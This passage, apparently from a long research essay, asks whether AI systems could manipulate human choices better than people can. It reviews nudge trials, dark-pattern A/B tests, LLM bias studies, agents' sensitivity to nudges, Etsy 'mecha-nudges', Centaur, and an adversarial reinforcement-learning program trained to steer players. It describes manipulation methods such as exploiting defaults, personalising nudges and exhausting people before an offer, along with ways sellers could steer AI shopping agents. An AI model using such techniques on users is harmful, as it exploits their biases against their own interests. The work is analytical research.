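Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges. Academics more often dealt with people face to face or changed how choices were laid out, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails. A lack of academic talent in government doesn't seem to be the problem, since the trials involving university researchers raised take-up by 1.0 point, while those of the Behavioural Insights Team's office, which had no academic involvement, raised it by 1.7.

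The government figure also helps explain the dispute over d. Average take-up without a nudge was 17.2%, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome at that level is about 0.38. Dividing 0.014 by 0.38 gives a d of about 0.04, the same as Maier and colleagues' estimate. The match is partly luck, because the two sets of studies barely overlap. Still, it shows that "no evidence for nudging" and DellaVigna and Linos's "highly statistically significant" can describe effects of the same size. With 23 million people, even a small effect is easy to detect, and it can be worth having because adding a paragraph to a letter the government was already going to send costs almost nothing.

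### Predicting what will work, and testing it

DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and practitioners to predict the nudge units' average effect. The median forecast was 4 percentage points, almost three times the true figure. The median among people who design nudges for a living was much closer, at 1.95 points. Forecasters more familiar with academic journals had probably learned from the inflated results published there. An AI model trained on the same literature might also overestimate the effects, which is one reason to test its forecasts on unpublished trials.

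Predicting an average is also easier than predicting which of several designs will work best. Szaszi and colleagues write that experts struggle to forecast an intervention's effect even when they know the population, the setting, the timing and how the organisers will carry it out.

Experts can get round this by trying several designs at once. The British tax authority worked with researchers to send 100,000 taxpayers reminder letters, each with one of five messages. Deceptive Design reports that the best message beat the worst by 3.8 percentage points. The worst told people that nine out of ten people pay their tax on time. The best said nearly the same thing, but specified people in the UK and added that the reader was in the very small minority who hadn't paid yet. Both messages relied on people's tendency to do what others do, but nobody could have predicted from that principle alone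 how much the extra sentence would matter.

The British government also tested eight versions of a web page that invited people to join the organ donor register after they had renewed their vehicle tax. Among more than a million visitors, 2.3% of those who saw the plain version signed up, compared with 3.2% of those who saw the best version, which included a question about whether they would accept a transplant if they needed one. That difference of 0.9 percentage points amounts to 9,000 extra registered donors for every million visitors. To outperform these teams, an AI system would need to find a more effective message than the best of eight human ones, or an equally effective message with less testing.

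### Designs that serve the designer

Companies use the same method but judge success by profit. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a page to different users and compares the results. Deceptive Design points out that once a version has proved more profitable, the company is likely to adopt it with little further discussion, whether or not users understand what they are agreeing to. A company can therefore exploit a bias without anyone intending to. A designer can try a pre-ticked box because it looks tidier, and the company will keep it because it makes more money when people forget to untick it.

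The effects can be far larger than those of government letters. Chile's consumer protection agency showed over 70,000 people different cookie consent screens, which ask users whether a website may track them. When the screen rejected tracking by default instead of accepting it, the share of people who rejected tracking rose by 86 percentage points. A choice that depends this heavily on the default reveals very little about what users want, even though companies that accept tracking by default can say that users consented.

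The behavioural economist Dan Ariely ran a smaller test, in which students chose between subscriptions to *The Economist*. When he offered web access for $59 or print and web together for $125, 32 of 100 students chose the more expensive option. He gave another 100 students the same two options plus print alone for $125. None chose print alone, but 84 chose print and web, presumably because getting web access free looked like a bargain. Had the students been paying, adding the third option would have raised revenue from $8,012 to $11,444, a 43% increase. But they weren't paying, and people are probably more careful with real money.

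A short A/B test can mislead even when real money is at stake. Automatic renewal lost subscribers in the long run at the newspaper Miller and colleagues studied, but a short test could easily have favoured it. Testing protects a company from bad guesses about its customers only for as long as the test lasts, and an AI system that learns from immediate sales would miss the same long-term effects.

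### What a machine would have to beat

The human benchmark for an AI system depends on what the system controls. If it only writes messages, it should be compared with letters and web pages that shift choices by a percentage point or two, written by teams that can test several versions and keep the best. If it can set defaults, it might shift choices by tens of percentage points, but this would be little evidence of skill, because a pre-ticked box works equally well no matter who ticked it. To show that an AI system is better than people at steering choices, researchers would have to give both the same means of influence.

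DellaVigna and Linos think their figure of 1.4 points is probably a lower bound on what behavioural science can achieve. Government rules largely prevented the units from changing defaults, which tend to have larger effects. The figure is also an average over all the versions tested, whereas an organisation can adopt the best one and build on it.

Public nudges are also usually one-off messages, whereas a company with an app on someone's phone can keep sending them. Repetition can make nudges more effective. Mertens and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 600,000 American households, some of which regularly received letters comparing their energy use with that of similar neighbours. These households cut their use by an average of 2%, about the same as the short-term effect of an 11 to 20% rise in electricity prices. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, after the letters stop,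 their effect fades by 10 to 20% a year.

Most public nudges also treat everyone the same way, which can hide large effects. Suppose one message raises sign-ups by 10 percentage points among half of readers and lowers them by 8 among the other half, while a second message does the reverse. Sending either message to everyone would raise sign-ups by only 1 point on average. A sender who knew which half each reader belonged to could send each the message that works for them and raise sign-ups by 10 points.

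Nobody knows how far real nudges resemble this example. Szaszi and colleagues calculate that, if publication bias is severe, 95% of nudge effects lie between −0.92 and 1.08, a wide range around a tiny average. But that range describes variation between studies, which used different nudges in different places, and some of it may come from publication bias. It doesn't show how much individuals differ in their responses to the same message. Personalisation could achieve far more than any letter if people differ a lot in ways that their past behaviour reveals, but even a perfect record of that behaviour would be of little use to a seller if the differences are mostly random.

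Nudges may depend less on secrecy than one would expect. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites a review which found that nudges work about equally well whether or not people are told about them. The same review found that they work better when people already want the option they are being nudged towards, so we should be cautious about using evidence from public nudges to judge how well manipulation works. A government that reminds people to save is encouraging something most of them want to do, whereas a gym that profits when members stay at home would be encouraging something most of them don't want.

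## Whether AI systems control their own choices better than people

The argument's first premise is that the AI system chooses more consistently than people do. Researchers can test this by giving language models, the systems behind chatbots, the questions that psychologists used to reveal biases in people. They ask a model each question many times, because its answer can change, and check whether it answers like a consistent chooser or like most humans.

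Early work supported the idea that AI systems control their own choices better than people. A 2023 study by Chen and co-authors, cited in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo made more economically rational choices than people in several areas, and that its choices varied less. That model is now very old. Bini and colleagues tested twelve models themselves, and their results were much more mixed.

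### Human preferences, better beliefs

The twelve models were a large model, a smaller version of it and an older model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers asked every model 16 questions, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as judgements of probability.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised one of the preference questions in the 1970s. In the first scenario, you have just received $1,000 and can either take another $500 or toss a coin for another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you have received $2,000 and can either give up $500 or toss a coin and lose either $1,000 or nothing. In both scenarios, the safe option leaves you with $1,500 and the coin leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people still take the safe option in the first scenario and toss the coin in the second. GPT-4,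 Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 attempts. Llama 3 70B always took the safe option in both, which Bini and colleagues count as the rational answer.

The belief questions have correct answers. One tests for the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of heads makes tails more likely next time. All four large models always avoided it. The table counts the questions on which each large model gave one kind of answer in a clear majority of attempts.

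| Model | Preference questions answered rationally (of 6) | Preference questions answered like most humans (of 6) | Belief questions answered rationally (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The new large models were 41 percentage points more likely than the older ones to answer a belief question rationally, but 23 points less likely to answer a preference question rationally. Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same way. Google's older model got two of the ten belief questions right, its newer small model five, and its newer large model all ten. Among Anthropic's models, the number of human-like answers to preference questions rose from one to three to four, in the same order.

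The trend in preferences is based on only six questions. The comparison by size is also rough, because Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, though it came out a year later and scores slightly higher on a standard test of knowledge.

Bini and colleagues suggest that the split comes from training. Developers adjust models to produce answers that human raters like, which could make the models' preferences more human. More data and computing power could help models find the right answer when there is one. Bini and colleagues haven't tested either explanation. If they are right, developers may be making models better at statistics but less consistent in their preferences.

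The researchers also tried to correct the biases. Telling the models in one sentence to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions, though the second increase could easily be chance. On three questions about risk, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no further improvement. The researchers then replaced the procedure with a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human mistakes and told the models to avoid them. This lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points compared with the single sentence.

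Since these questions are famous, the models may have learned the answers. That could explain both halves of the result, because textbooks give the right answers to probability puzzles but report what most people choose in puzzles about risk. It would also fit the failure of the last correction, which showed the models the typical human answers.

Two further tests make this less likely to be the whole explanation. In the first, six of the models looked at charts of newly simulated random series and forecast the next values. The small models expected each value to stay too close to the one before, as people do, while the large models' forecasts were about right. In the second, the models decided how much to invest in 1,000 stocks after seeing charts of their prices. Visually striking price movements, which also influence human investors, affected the large models' investments more than the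 small ones'.

But the large models made the same mistake as people when they had to forecast five steps ahead instead of one. They also made it in one-step forecasts after Bini and colleagues told them what kind of process had generated the series, though that information makes no difference to people.

### Present bias without a present

One of the preference questions tested for present bias. A present-biased person might choose €100 today over €110 tomorrow, but €110 in 31 days over €100 in 30 days. After 30 days, she will face the first choice and want to change her mind. GPT-4 answered this kind of question consistently in all 100 attempts. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the present-biased answer in all 100, and Llama 3 70B gave it in 93.

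So three of the four large models answered as people with poor self-control would. But it isn't clear whether they would also behave that way, because a model that picks €100 today doesn't receive any money. The gym member stays at home because the effort is unpleasant on the day, and answering a survey question involves no such effort. The models may only have been reproducing how people talk about money.

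GPT-4's consistent answers are equally weak evidence that it would stick to a plan. Each of the 100 attempts was a separate conversation, so the model never had to remember a plan or keep to one. Consistency between two answers is only a small part of self-control. A proper test would have a model make a plan and work on it for a long time, then offer it an easier or more immediately rewarding alternative.

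Even if a model is present-biased, this might not limit it much in practice, because a company can use scheduling software to compensate for the bias, as it does with its staff.

### Guessing what other people will guess

A model can also do worse than people because it is more rational. In a game economists call the beauty contest, every player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone chose at random, the average would be about 50 and the winning number 33. But if everyone works this out and picks 33, the winning number is 22, and the same reasoning repeats until it reaches 0. Once everyone picks 0, nobody can do better by switching to another number.

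Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models play 16 versions of this game that earlier researchers had run with people. They collected 50 answers from each model for each version. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, reports that people in the two-thirds version picked 36.73 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. When the target was half the average, people picked about 27, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 12.72 and Llama 4 Maverick 2.00. The small Llama models guessed about as high as people or higher, while the largest guessed much closer to zero.

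Dolan says the models often outperform humans, but a low number wins only if the other players choose low numbers too. Among people who average 36.73, the winning number is about 24, so a model that picks 3 will usually lose to a person who picks 25. When the target is half the average, the best number against people is about 13.5. Claude's average was close to this, while Llama's was closer to the theoretical solution and would have done worse. To beat people, a player has to know how far their reasoning falls short of perfect. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of behavioural science tests for AI models, accounts for this by using records of real human players in its version of the game.

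With only two players, a player who picks 0 can't lose, because two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number. The models picked low numbers in this version, but none of them correctly explained why 0 can't lose.

When told to play as someone angry, or as someone who tends not to reflect, the models did imitate less careful players and chose higher numbers, as such people do. Similarly, Bini and colleagues found that telling models to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors reduced rational answers about preferences by 3.9 percentage points. A model's consistency therefore depends partly on its instructions, and a chatbot told to sound like a friend may make different choices from one told to sound like an accountant.

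### Nudging AI agents

Language models increasingly work as agents that take actions such as clicking through web pages or placing orders. An agent that chooses products will meet the same defaults and recommendations as a human shopper. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compares how 14 models respond to them with how people do.

They used a game in which the player picks one of several baskets of prizes. The player knows how many points each type of prize is worth but not how many of each a basket contains, and usually loses 2 points for each number revealed. For example, a basket with eight prizes worth 19 points each and four worth 11 points each is worth 8 × 19 + 4 × 11 = 196 points, so a player who revealed three numbers before choosing it would earn 190. Someone who chose at random without revealing anything would earn 150 on average, and the best strategy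 earns about 184. The human results came from an earlier experiment with the same game.

The first nudge offered one basket as the default. People chose this basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% of the time with it. Seven models accepted the default significantly more often than people did, and four of these accepted it every time. This did them no harm, because the default basket had the most prizes and so was usually a good choice. With the default on offer, people earned 175 points on average, and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179.

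The second nudge recommended a basket picked at random and revealed one of its numbers for free. When the recommendation came at the start, people took it 35% of the time, and eight models took it significantly more often. When it came after the player had already chosen a basket, people switched to it 25% of the time, while many models switched between 42% and 77% of the time. But o3 Mini, which had accepted early recommendations too readily, accepted only 7% of late ones. The timing of a random recommendation doesn't affect its value, so these models were responding to something irrelevant.

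People earned about as much with these recommendations as without them. Most models earned less than people, though several had already earned less before any nudging.

The third nudge made it cheaper to look up the numbers for one type of prize. This helps when that prize is worth the most but is otherwise a distraction. When another prize was worth more, people still looked up the cheaper numbers first 57% of the time, and eight models did so 83% to 100% of the time.

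Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people on any of these nudges. They are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act. When Cherep and colleagues limited GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, it accepted 99% of defaults and 64% of early recommendations. With medium reasoning, it accepted defaults less often than people did. But in the game with defaults, even low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium reasoning about 100 times as much. A company trying to save money could therefore deploy a model with less reasoning than it used in tests, making it much easier to steer.

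In games without a default, GPT-5 earned 167 points and people earned 161, so it was slightly better at the task. But other models earned as much as people while searching very differently. Some weaker models either chose a basket without revealing anything or spent points to uncover whole rows and columns. Developers who look only at the final score may not notice that a model did well because the nudge happened to point to a good basket.

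Results like these go out of date quickly. An earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), tested eight models and found that neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor showing examples of human play fixed their hypersensitivity. A year later, several newer models had largely overcome it. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the frontier models of 2026 may be even harder to nudge. But newer models aren't necessarily more consistent in every way. In experiments by Bini and colleagues, newer models had less rational preferences than older ones.

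The basket game is also much simpler than a real website. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more realistic online shopping tasks and found that nudges influenced them there too. The same laboratory also used an AI image editor to find changes to pictures that made models more likely to choose what the pictures showed, and the changes also worked on people. This counts against the argument from self-control, because a seller could use a model that shares human weaknesses to find out what works on humans, but could not use a perfectly consistent model this way.

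### Product pages that suit AI agents

If AI agents are easy to influence, sellers have a reason to write product listings for them. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for signs of this in over six million listings on the online marketplace Etsy. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in how options are presented that influences AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. For example, adding "high customer satisfaction" to a description might sway an agent, though a human who can see the reviews would probably ignore it.

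They measured how much a listing's text helps predict whether an AI agent will select the product. The measure draws on Bayesian persuasion, the theory behind the prosecutor's choice of investigation, with the agent in the judge's place. Agents selected the product in half of the decisions in their data, so someone who hadn't read the text could only give each decision a probability of 50%. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, as much as in a coin toss. If the text allows a reader to give the actual decision a probability of 80%, the uncertainty falls to −log₂(0.8) = 0.32 bits, and the text contains 0.68 bits of usable information. The amount depends on the reader. A description in French, for example, contains very little usable information for someone who doesn't know the language.

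Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini select or pass on each listing, and trained a smaller model to predict these decisions, once with the listing's text and once without it. The text of listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contained an average of 0.645 bits of information about the decision, and the text of later ones contained 0.143 bits more. Since the maximum is 1 bit, the increase was 40% of the largest possible. It is roughly equivalent to raising the predicted probability of GPT-5-mini's actual decision from 78% to 86%.

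For human readers, the later listings contained 0.015 bits less, with a 95% interval from −0.044 to 0.014, so there was little or no change. However, the two figures come from different methods. The human participants estimated how well someone else could predict their choice from the listing, and people may not be good at judging this.

Frey and Ethayarajh tested whether the increase in usable information could come from sellers using ChatGPT to write their listings. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite old listings without changing the facts, which added only 0.018 bits of usable information. They also found no increase in descriptions of medicines, which follow fixed templates. On Etsy, usable information jumped after ChatGPT's release, declined, and then rose again once ChatGPT could search live web pages in late 2024. This timing is consistent with listings adapting to AI agents, but many other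 things changed over those years, and the researchers don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

The increase also doesn't mean that agents became more likely to buy, because a text is more informative in this sense even if it makes rejection easier to predict, as the word "junk" does. Among recent listings, an extra bit was associated with 15.5% more customer reviews after adjusting for the seller and the listing's age, but reviews are only indirect evidence of sales. Sellers also may not have had agents in mind, since some may have copied successful competitors without knowing why their listings worked.

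Even so, in an interview in Dolan's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (2026), Cherep warns that third parties could exploit agents' strong response to presentation to influence what they choose for people. A shopper who doesn't trust herself with countdown timers and special offers might delegate her shopping to an agent, and then get whatever the seller has steered the agent into choosing.

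## Whether AI systems predict human choices better than experts

The argument's second premise is that an AI system can predict how people depart from consistent choice. A newspaper might correctly predict that 20% of its trial readers will cancel, or that one particular reader will, without knowing whether a discount would keep her. Suppose Anna has a 90% chance of cancelling whatever the newspaper offers, while Ben has a 40% chance, which a discount would lower to 10%. A model that predicts cancellations accurately would give Anna the higher risk score, and the newspaper would waste its discount on her.

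### Formulas against expert judgement

Even simple formulas can predict better than experts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*, Camerer (2019) traces this finding to the clinician Paul Meehl, who in 1954 collected 22 studies that compared clinicians' judgements with simple formulas. The formula matched or beat the average clinician in every study. A later review of 117 studies found only six in which clinicians did better on average.

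Experts are often good at choosing which information to consider but bad at combining it. Meehl pointed out that nobody at a supermarket checkout guesses the total by looking at the shopping, because the clerk can add up the prices.

Even a crude sum can predict well. The psychologist Robyn Dawes scored students on a doctoral programme at the University of Oregon by giving equal weight to their test results, their grades and the quality of their previous university. These scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19. The comparison is rough, because it covers only the 111 students who got in and stayed, and some of the staff who rated them had probably helped to admit them. Camerer says he has never persuaded an admissions committee to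 calculate such scores.

Dawes also built a formula that imitated the committee by giving each measure the weight the committee seemed to give it. The formula applied these weights in the same way to every student and reached 0.25, slightly better than the committee itself. Consistency can therefore improve prediction a little, which gives the argument from self-control some support. But the three-part score did much better by using different weights.

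Experts can still know things that a formula leaves out. In a study of managers who forecast product sales and coupon use, averaging their forecasts with a statistical model's gave better predictions than the model alone.

### Why people learn too much from a few cases

Camerer suggests that human judgement resembles badly done machine learning, because people are "born to overfit". A rule overfits when it captures chance patterns in the cases used to form it and then fails on new ones.

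Suppose a gym manager wants to predict which new members will stop coming, and has records of ten past members. Seven stopped and three stayed. If she predicts that everyone will stop, she is right about seven of the ten. Then she notices that the three who stayed were a violinist, a man with a red bag and a woman who joined on a Tuesday, and that none of the seven who stopped fit these descriptions. She adds an exception for each, and now her rule is right about all ten.

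If these details have nothing to do with attendance, 70% of the new members who match them will stop coming too, so her rule will be right about only 30% of them. If a fifth of new members match, her rule will be right 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the time. The simple rule, which fit the past data less well, would have been right 70% of the time.

Researchers who build prediction models guard against this by penalising complicated rules and by testing every rule on cases it hasn't seen. People rarely do either. In a 1965 experiment that Camerer describes, 32 clinicians and students read about a man's life in four stages and answered 25 five-option multiple-choice questions about him after each stage. Guessing would have scored 20%. They scored 26% after the first few sentences and 28% after five more pages, but their confidence rose from 33% to 53%. The experienced clinicians were no more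 accurate than the students.

Camerer presents the comparison with machine learning as speculative. If it is right, a salesperson who remembers every customer may become more confident in her judgement without becoming more accurate, and a well-built model with the same records would have an advantage.

However, experts have theories as well as intuitions, and the theories are harder to beat. In one study, 315 people put a price on simple gambles. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, predicted those prices with only two adjustable numbers, about as well as a machine-learning model with 175 variables. Another study predicted which of three moves people would choose in new games. Guessing was wrong 66.7% of the time, a theory of limited strategic thinking 31.6% and a machine-learned rule 29.8%. Because people choose differently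 in the same game, no method that made a single prediction per game could have had an error rate below 28.7%, so the theory had left little room for improvement.

### Centaur

These studies used small datasets. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and co-authors combined machine learning with much larger experiments to look for better theories of how people decide. The language model Centaur extends this approach to many more kinds of task. Its developers, Binz, Akata and colleagues, wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, covering over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). A typical transcript describes two slot machines, then lists which one the participant chose each time and how many points it gave.

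The researchers kept the original parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number, which they trained to predict each participant's next choice. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor, so a company with good records of its customers' choices could afford to do something similar.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with plain Llama and with the leading cognitive models, which are mathematical theories psychologists designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where they compared them. They then tested Centaur on experiments that differed from any in its training data.

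The models gave a probability for each possible choice, and their scores depended on the probability they gave to the choice the person made. The table converts the average scores back into typical probabilities.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options in a task that used to have two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
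| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur has a modest advantage in predicting the choices of new people. Its logic result is weaker than it looks, because the questions came from the American law school entrance test, which normally offers five answers. If these questions did too, assigning each answer an equal probability would have scored 20%, so Centaur, though better than Llama, would have done no better than chance.

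More importantly, Centaur was compared with formulas. Outperforming them doesn't show that it would predict choices better than a behavioural scientist who could read the same transcripts, let alone a team that could run a trial. The training data also contains little information about participants' age, personality or income, which a seller would want to use to tell customers apart.

### What Centaur may have learned

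Centaur's input usually includes the same person's earlier choices. People often repeat themselves, so a model could predict well by continuing the pattern without understanding the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur beat the cognitive models even when they gave it no task at all. In other tasks, it did poorly once they removed the earlier choices.

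Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar check on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. In one, participants see how leafy and branchy a tree is and decide whether to plant it. Liu and Ding removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always choose the letter J, or deleted everything except the letters participants had pressed. Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it saw only the letters.

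The test with only the letters is the most damaging. With the instructions removed, the text still described the trees and the points they earned, so a careful reader could have worked out the task. Telling Centaur to choose J is also an odd way to test prediction, because the people whose choices it had to predict were never told to do so. Centaur did best with the original text, so it must have been using something besides the sequence of letters. Liu and Ding accept that the general approach could still work.

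Centaur's developers had not answered questions about a critical follow-up study when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but their original paper partly addresses the criticism. In three experiments, they had Centaur play by itself, so it saw only its own earlier choices. In a slot machine task, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In another task, its simulated players differed in how they learned, much as real people do. A model that could only continue human patterns should have struggled in these two tasks, though both resembled experiments in its training data.

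Other critics object that Centaur doesn't explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it proposes no mechanisms of thought and could be fitted to any behaviour, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's answers doesn't show that a system reaches them as people do. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a newspaper doesn't need such a theory to predict which subscribers will cancel. If a reader has ignored five renewal emails, the newspaper can expect her to ignore the sixth, even if it doesn't know why she ignores them.

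The newspaper needs an explanation more when it wants to try something new, because her past behaviour was a response to the old emails. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that simple changes to an experiment can make Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways, because the basic limits of the human mind don't apply to it. Anyone who wants to steer people has to change the situation those people face, so they would be relying on Centaur in the kind of case where it might fail.

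### Predicting one person's bias from a conversation

Camerer expects companies to predict how much each customer is willing to pay and set personal prices accordingly. He thinks this would hurt people who buy out of habit and help those clever enough to appear reluctant to buy.

A chatbot could base such predictions on what a customer has just told it. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested this with 1,648 people, who chatted with a bot about a topic such as music before it gave them a decision problem. Three of the six problems tested framing, and the other three tested status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. In one of the status quo problems, people chose between jobs at two colleges, and the bot told some of them that they already worked at one.

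The researchers then asked language models to predict each person's choice. They gave the models the problem alone, then added the person's demographic details and an instruction to answer as a participant, and finally added the earlier conversation. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 was right.

| Problem | Problem alone | With personal details | With details and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between a safe and a risky plan | 52% | 62% | 60% |
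| Restaurant distance in miles or minutes | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| Public transport or car | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Dividing a safety budget | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Choosing an investment | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Choosing a college job | 61% | 56% | 53% |

The conversation clearly helped the models predict transport and investment choices, but they don't seem to have learned much about the individuals. When Pilli and Nallur replaced people's replies with random text, accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that the models were mainly using the structure of the conversation, not what people had said.

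A model can also improve at this task without distinguishing between people. There were two investments to choose from, so reversing all of GPT-4.1's first answers would have raised its accuracy from 28% to 72%. Much of its actual rise to 76% could have come from switching to the more popular investment for nearly everyone. A seller could get the same benefit from knowing which option most customers prefer.

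GPT-4.1 did better at predicting whether a bias would appear in a group. Pilli and Nallur ran each problem after an easy conversation and after a demanding one, for a total of 12 tests. With a minimal instruction, the model showed a bias in all six tests where people did, and in three of the six where they didn't. When the researchers told it to be highly susceptible to biases, it showed a bias in five of the six tests where people didn't.

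The model also greatly exaggerated the size of the effects. In the college problem after an easy conversation, the bias in people was about as large as the difference between 50% and 72% choosing an option, compared with 1% and 99% in the model. This may be partly because the researchers set the models to always give their most likely answer, which turns a slight preference into a unanimous one. A company that took these simulations literally would greatly overestimate the effects of its nudges, as did the academics who forecast the results of the American nudge units.

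The two kinds of conversation also made it possible to test whether models could predict the effect of changing the situation. In the demanding conversation, people had to compare several musicians' fees and ratings and remember the details. Afterwards, framing had a larger effect on their choices about transport and the risky plan, while status quo bias stayed about the same. A chatbot could presumably exploit this by tiring people out before presenting an offer.

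GPT-4.1 with the minimal instruction got the direction wrong for transport, where its framing effect shrank slightly. Across the six problems, the changes in its biases had a correlation of 0.60 with the changes in people's. This rose to 0.77 when the researchers told it to be biased, but with only six problems, even that could be due to chance. GPT-5 did worse with the minimal instruction. Its correlation was −0.77, so its biases tended to grow where people's shrank, and it was right about whether a bias was present in only 4 of the 12 tests. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily predict people's choices more accurately, though GPT-5 dates from 2025 and later models may do better.

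### Believing that an AI has predicted you

People may choose differently because they think an AI system has predicted their choice, even if it hasn't. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this using Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The researchers told participants that the contents were already fixed.

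Taking both boxes earns $1 more, whatever is in Box B. But someone might reason that if she takes only Box B, the system has probably predicted this and put $3 in it. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning, because she treats her own choice as evidence about the prediction.

In the larger of two paid experiments, with 601 people, 15.3% took only Box B when a random process had supposedly filled it. When the researchers falsely said an AI system had predicted the choice, the share rose to 42% among people who had first chatted with the system and 45% among those who hadn't.

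Philosophers disagree about whether taking one box is a mistake when the predictor is reliable, and Naito and Shirado don't call it irrational. But on average, the participants put the system's accuracy at only about 62%. Someone who believes this, and treats their own choice as evidence of what the system predicted, should expect 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 from taking Box B alone and 0.62 × $1 + 0.38 × $4 = $2.14 from taking both. On this reasoning, taking one box has the higher expected payoff only if the accuracy is above two-thirds. Some participants may have believed that it was, but those who took one box didn't rate the system significantly higher than those who took both.

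The researchers also gave people everyday versions of the puzzle, such as a job interview and a coupon for mobile data. People chose the equivalent of one box in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% when an AI system had supposedly predicted their choice and 36.6% when a human expert had. These choices were hypothetical, but they provide no evidence that predictions by AI have a special influence, since those by a human expert had a larger effect.

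Another 201 people played the paid game five times and saw the result after each round. For half of them, the system always "predicted" that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. Fewer of them chose only Box B as the rounds went on, but 30.6% still did in the last round and earned nothing. Across both groups, the system's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although its predictions never changed. Accuracy rose because the players adapted to the system, but anyone who looked only at the accuracy would have thought the system was learning about them.

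## Experiments in which a machine sets the rewards

Predicting what someone will do gives a system no influence unless it can act on the prediction. Some researchers have therefore let a program set people's rewards, to test whether it could steer them towards a particular option. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tried this with three simple online games. They call the program an adversary, although the same method can also steer people towards outcomes that are good for them.

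In the first game, the player chooses 100 times between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. A smiley face means she has won a cent, and a sad face means she has won nothing. Before each choice, the adversary puts a reward on one square, both or neither. The player sees only the result for the square she picks. The researchers choose one square in advance as the target, and the adversary has to get her to choose it as often as possible.

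This would be easy if the adversary could reward every choice of the target and nothing else, so the researchers required exactly 25 rewards on each square. Once a square has had 25 rewards, it gets no more, and if it has had only 20 by the end of trial 95, it gets one on each of the last five trials. The adversary can therefore favour the target only through the timing of the rewards.

### Training against a simulated player

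Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary against a simulation because learning by trial and error would take far more games than people could play.

They began with records of 484 people who had played the game without an adversary, and fitted a recurrent neural network with only ten units to their choices. After each trial, the network updated a running summary of the game with the player's choice and its result, then gave a probability for each possible next choice. The researchers adjusted the network to give higher probabilities to the choices people had made.

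They froze this network, which they call the learner model, and had it play the game in place of a person. They then trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that lead to more reward. The adversary earned a reward of its own every time the learner model chose the target. On each trial it received the learner model's summary and choice probabilities, the trial number and a count of the rewards it had already placed on each square. Because a reward on one trial can affect every later choice, it had to learn which placements led to more choices of the target over the whole game. The researchers trained it with 18 different combinations of settings, tested each in 2,000 simulated games at several stages of training and kept the best.

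Finally, they ran the adversary on 157 new people recruited online. The learner model now followed each person's choices and results instead of making its own choices. It updated its summary and passed this to the adversary, which set the next rewards. An adversary that responds to the player in this way is called closed-loop, while an open-loop adversary receives no information about what the player does.

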